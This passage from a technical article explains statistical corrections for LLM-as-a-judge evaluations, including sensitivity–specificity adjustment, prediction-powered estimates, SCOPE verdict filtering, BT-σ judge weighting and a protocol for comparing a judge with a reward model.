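true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge prefers X on 60% of prompts, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75. The corrected win rate is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.60, or 58%. If the specificity is 0.65 instead, the corrected win rate is 0.25 / 0.50, or 50%, and X no longer has a lead.

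If the judge is equally accurate whichever response people prefer, its errors pull the win rate towards 50%, and the correction moves it back away from 50%. If the judge favours X, the correction lowers X's win rate. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge picks X equally often whichever response people prefer, so the formula divides by zero and no correction is possible.

This version allows only two outcomes, so a developer has to decide how to handle ties and verdicts that flip when the responses are swapped. If the judge can't declare a tie, calling it once per pair, with the responses in random order, gives every pair a usable verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also extend the method to three or more outcomes in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but this takes more labels because there are more error rates to estimate.

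The developer can use the correction without knowing why the judge makes mistakes. Adjusting for one particular bias, as length-controlled win rates do, is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives an example from a set of news summaries in which people tended to rate the longer ones higher. Adjusting for length lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 52% to 43%.

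### How precise is a corrected win rate?

A corrected win rate is uncertain because the judge saw a limited number of pairs, and because people labelled only some pairs for measuring its sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty in one formula. If t is the corrected rate, p the observed rate, n the number of judge verdicts, and m_X and m_Y the numbers of labelled pairs on which people preferred X and Y, then:

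variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m_X + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_Y] / (sens + spec − 1)²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for samples with few labels.)

In the example with a specificity of 0.75, suppose the developer has 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels split evenly between X and Y. The raw win rate is 60%, plus or minus 3 points, and the corrected rate is 58%, plus or minus 10. The raw interval is narrower only because it leaves out the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

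The 200 human labels alone would give an interval of about 7 points on each side, which is narrower than the corrected judge's interval. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected interval would still be 9 points on each side. To get an interval of 5 points on each side, the developer would need about 650 human labels with the judge, but only about 370 without it.

Lee and colleagues mention a much smaller number, about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide in total. But the corrected rate in that example is 0%, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off, and close comparisons need more labels.

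They also worked out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate whichever response is better, its accuracy has to be above about 85.4%, and the true win rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. At 90% accuracy, the true win rate has to be between 17% and 83%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. But GPT-4.1 mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is worth using can depend on the task.

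The correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots, including GPT-4 and Vicuna, by win rate and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data.

| Judge | Share of pairs used to measure the judge's errors | Exact ranking recovered, raw | Exact ranking recovered, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
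| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was nearly right, so correcting it with few labels added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. With four times as many labels, the correction helped.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a system meets a required standard. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same kind of error rates in a statistical test that limits how often false positives occur.

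### One correction for several systems

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every new system would save a lot of labelling. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every system.

Suppose the developer measured the specificity of 0.75 on another system's responses, but the judge's specificity on X's responses is 0.65. The shared correction changes X's observed rate from 60% to 58%, but the true rate is 50%, so the developer would report a lead that X doesn't have.

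Such differences are likely. *JuStRank* found that when people preferred one system about 80% of the time, some judges preferred it more than 90% of the time. If people and the judge saw the same prompts, the judge would have to choose the stronger system on at least half the pairs where people preferred the weaker one. Its specificity would then be 50% or less, whereas it is probably much higher when the systems are evenly matched.

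*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested shared corrections on exam questions with known answers. The judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect rather than comparing pairs, but the formula is the same. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
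|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. The raw verdicts already put Gemma behind, and the correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4.

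The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates by a factor of 1.7 when J is 0.6 and by a factor of five when J is 0.2. In biology, J was only 0.09 to 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 to 0.53 for Qwen's. Measuring each model's error rates separately avoided the false certainty, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful (−64 to +53 points with Mistral Large).

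Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and checking whether the values differ. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning against using a shared correction. In mathematics, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still wrongly put Gemma behind. Similar values of J therefore don't show that a shared correction is safe, especially when two systems are nearly tied.

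Sharing one correction across models sometimes works. Kargi and Salinas used their one-parameter rescaling to turn judges' score gaps into win probabilities, then calculated Elo ratings from those probabilities instead of from wins and losses. For 55 models held out in turn, the ratings differed from the human ones by 17.9 points on average, which is less than 3 percentage points of win rate for evenly matched models. With plain wins and losses, the average error was 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. Each model faced many different opponents, which probably helped errors cancel, and the error for an unusual model could still be much larger than the average.

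### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on the other pairs − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

Suppose people prefer X on 57% of 200 labelled pairs, and the judge prefers X on 59% of the same pairs and on 60% of 1,000 others. The one-point difference between the judge's two rates suggests that the labelled pairs happened to be slightly unfavorable to X. Adding the full difference (λ = 1) raises the estimate from 57% to 58%, and adding half of it (λ = 0.5) raises the estimate to 57.5%.

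A constant bias cancels out because the judge's rate is added once and subtracted once. The developer sets λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts have little to do with people's preferences, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the human result. The sensitivity–specificity correction, by contrast, becomes unstable with a poor judge because it divides by a number close to zero.

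This greatly affects how many human labels a judge can save. The table shows how many each method needs to match the precision of 100 human labels used alone. The figures come from the two formulas, assuming evenly matched systems, unlimited judge verdicts, a large sample and a judge that is equally accurate in both directions.

| Judge's accuracy | Sensitivity–specificity correction | Prediction-powered estimate |
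|---|---|---|
| 70% | 525 | 84 |
| 80% | 178 | 64 |
| 85.4% | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 56 | 36 |
| 95% | 23 | 19 |

The 85.4% threshold therefore applies to the sensitivity–specificity correction but not to prediction-powered estimates. Recent judges agree with individual people on roughly 80% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding ties. At that level of agreement, a prediction-powered estimate would need about a third to a half fewer human labels, while the sensitivity–specificity correction wouldn't reduce the number needed.

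The saving depends on labelling a random sample of the pairs that the estimate covers. Lee and colleagues show that the prediction-powered estimate becomes biased if the labelled pairs come from an older comparison with a different true win rate. Their own correction remains unbiased in that case, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A developer with old labels and a stable judge might reasonably choose the correction, but the prediction-powered estimate is usually better when each comparison has fresh labels.

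In Fiedler's mathematics test, prediction-powered estimates put the difference between the models at about −1 point, close to the true +0.3. In biology, the estimates were right about which model was better, but put its lead at 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8. No method fully corrected the errors of such a poor judge.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applied the idea to product search at Amazon, estimating the share of the top four results that are relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 300 more queries lowered it to 3.45, about the same gain as labelling 20 more queries by hand. Increasing the 300 to 60,000 raised it back to 4.45. Extra judgments shouldn't raise the error when λ is well chosen, so this result suggests that λ needs to be set carefully.

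### Accepting only the reliable verdicts

Corrections to a win rate don't show which verdicts are wrong. A developer who needs reliable individual verdicts, for example as training data, can discard the uncertain ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a way to do this while keeping the error rate among the accepted verdicts below a chosen limit.

The software shows the judge each pair in both orders, averages the judge's token probabilities for response A, and computes the entropy of that average. Entropy measures uncertainty, and it falls steadily from its highest value at 50% to zero at 0% or 100%. Setting a maximum entropy is therefore the same as setting a minimum confidence.

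The developer chooses the threshold using pairs with human labels. For an error limit of 10%, SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that satisfies this condition on the labelled pairs:

number of errors − 0.10 × number of accepted verdicts ≤ −1

If a threshold accepts 100 verdicts, at most nine can be wrong. The −1 is there because the verdict on the new pair might also be wrong. If no threshold meets the condition, the software rejects every verdict.

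This works even if the judge's confidence is uncalibrated, as long as it is generally higher on the pairs the judge gets right. Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges on pairs that humans had not rated as ties, and got these results with a 10% limit.

| Judge | MT-Bench: errors if all verdicts accepted | MT-Bench: share accepted | RewardBench: errors if all verdicts accepted | RewardBench: share accepted |
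|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 25% | 24% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25% | 50% | 15% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22% | 50% | 12% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 54% | 13% | 94% |

In every case, just under 10% of the verdicts SCOPE accepted were wrong. On Chatbot Arena votes, it accepted 43% to 58% of verdicts. By comparison, accepting every MT-Bench verdict with a raw confidence above 90% gave error rates of 18% to 25%.

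SCOPE accepts few verdicts when the limit is strict or the questions are hard. With a 5% limit on MT-Bench, it accepted only 7% of Llama's verdicts and 2% of Qwen 7B's. With a 10% limit on JudgeBench, it accepted 2% of Qwen 7B's verdicts and 11% of Qwen 14B's.

About 200 labelled pairs were enough to get most of SCOPE's benefit, but the labels need to be accurate. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels cut the share of Llama's MT-Bench verdicts that SCOPE accepted from 55% to 2%, though the error rate stayed below the limit.

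Using a threshold on different data is riskier. Thresholds set on RewardBench gave error rates of 15% to 20% on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, well above the 10% limit. Badshah and colleagues offer a proof that the limit holds on average when new pairs resemble the labelled ones. However, the proof treats a new pair as interchangeable with the labelled pairs even after the developer has used those pairs to set the threshold. This appears to be a gap, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

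SCOPE also can't estimate a win rate on its own, because it mostly accepts pairs with a clear winner. A win rate based only on those pairs would describe just the easy comparisons, so people would need to label at least a sample of the rejected pairs.

### Weighting several judges without human labels

When there are no human labels at all, a developer can still combine several judges. A plain average gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, present BT-σ, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates each judge's reliability along with the quality of the responses:

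P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB) / σk))

All judges share the same quality scores s, but each has its own σ. If two responses have a score gap of 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 should prefer the better one with 88% probability, and a judge with a σ of 2 with only 62%. Software fits the scores and σ values together to all the judges' token probabilities, averaged over the two response orders. Judges with a smaller σ have more influence on the scores.

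The fit estimates a judge's reliability from its consistency. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match its preferences, so the fit gives it a larger σ. In tests with eight small open models, σ closely tracked how often each judge contradicted itself in this way. Judges with a smaller σ tended to agree more with people (a correlation of 0.72 on news summaries).

BT-σ modestly improved the rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries, reaching 0.505, compared with 0.45 for plain averaging and 0.49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The best of the eight judges, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 on its own. BT-σ is still useful because a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best. It also slightly outperformed temperature scaling, which used human ratings.

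However, consistent judges can still be inaccurate. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that BT-σ can't detect a bias that most of the judges consistently share, such as a preference for longer responses. The method also needs token probabilities, which in practice limited it to open models.

### Testing a judge and a reward model side by side

A developer with human votes can compare a judge and a reward model fairly by setting the rules before looking at the results. The following protocol would work for, say, 2,000 pairs.

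1. Collect new pairs from the systems and prompts that matter in practice, after both evaluators have finished training. Get the labels from people or correctness checks, never from a language model related to either evaluator. Set aside half the prompts for calibration and the other half for testing.

2. Run both evaluators on exactly the same pairs. Show each pair to the judge in both orders, and have the reward model score each response once. Save every verdict, probability and score, along with the judge's prompt and model version, so that other researchers can apply different rules later.

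3. Use one rule for ties. A correct verdict in each order earns a full point, and a correct verdict in only one order earns half. A declared tie or unreadable verdict counts as a coin toss for that call, and so does an exact tie between two reward-model scores. Under this rule, random guessing gets 50% for both evaluators, and the report should state that baseline. Leave out pairs that people called a tie for both evaluators, and report how many there were.

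4. Report the judge's flips, ties and unreadable verdicts separately as well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that methods which turn moderate differences into ties can hide real improvements, and a single accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this.

5. Calibrate both evaluators on the same held-out votes with the same one-parameter formula. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, shows that it can take either a direct pairwise signal or the difference between two separate scores, so it suits a judge and a reward model equally well. Then measure calibration error on the test half, and also average loss, since even a coin-flipper can be well calibrated.

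6. If the aim is to compare systems, estimate each win rate with both evaluators, counting human ties as half a win. Use fresh human labels for each comparison, and report sensitivity and specificity separately for each pair of systems. The intervals should include the uncertainty from calibration, which Sood notes is easy to leave out.

7. Put an interval on the difference between the evaluators, not just on each accuracy. The simplest way is to resample the prompts many times, keeping both evaluators' results for a prompt together, and recalculate the difference each time.

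Keeping both evaluators' results for each pair together matters because the judge and the reward model tend to find the same pairs easy. Suppose that, on 1,000 test pairs with no flips or ties, the judge is right on 780 and the reward model on 750. The judge alone is right on 120 pairs and the reward model alone on 90. The judge's lead is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 5.8. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets would give an interval from −0.7 to 6.7, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the lead could easily be chance.
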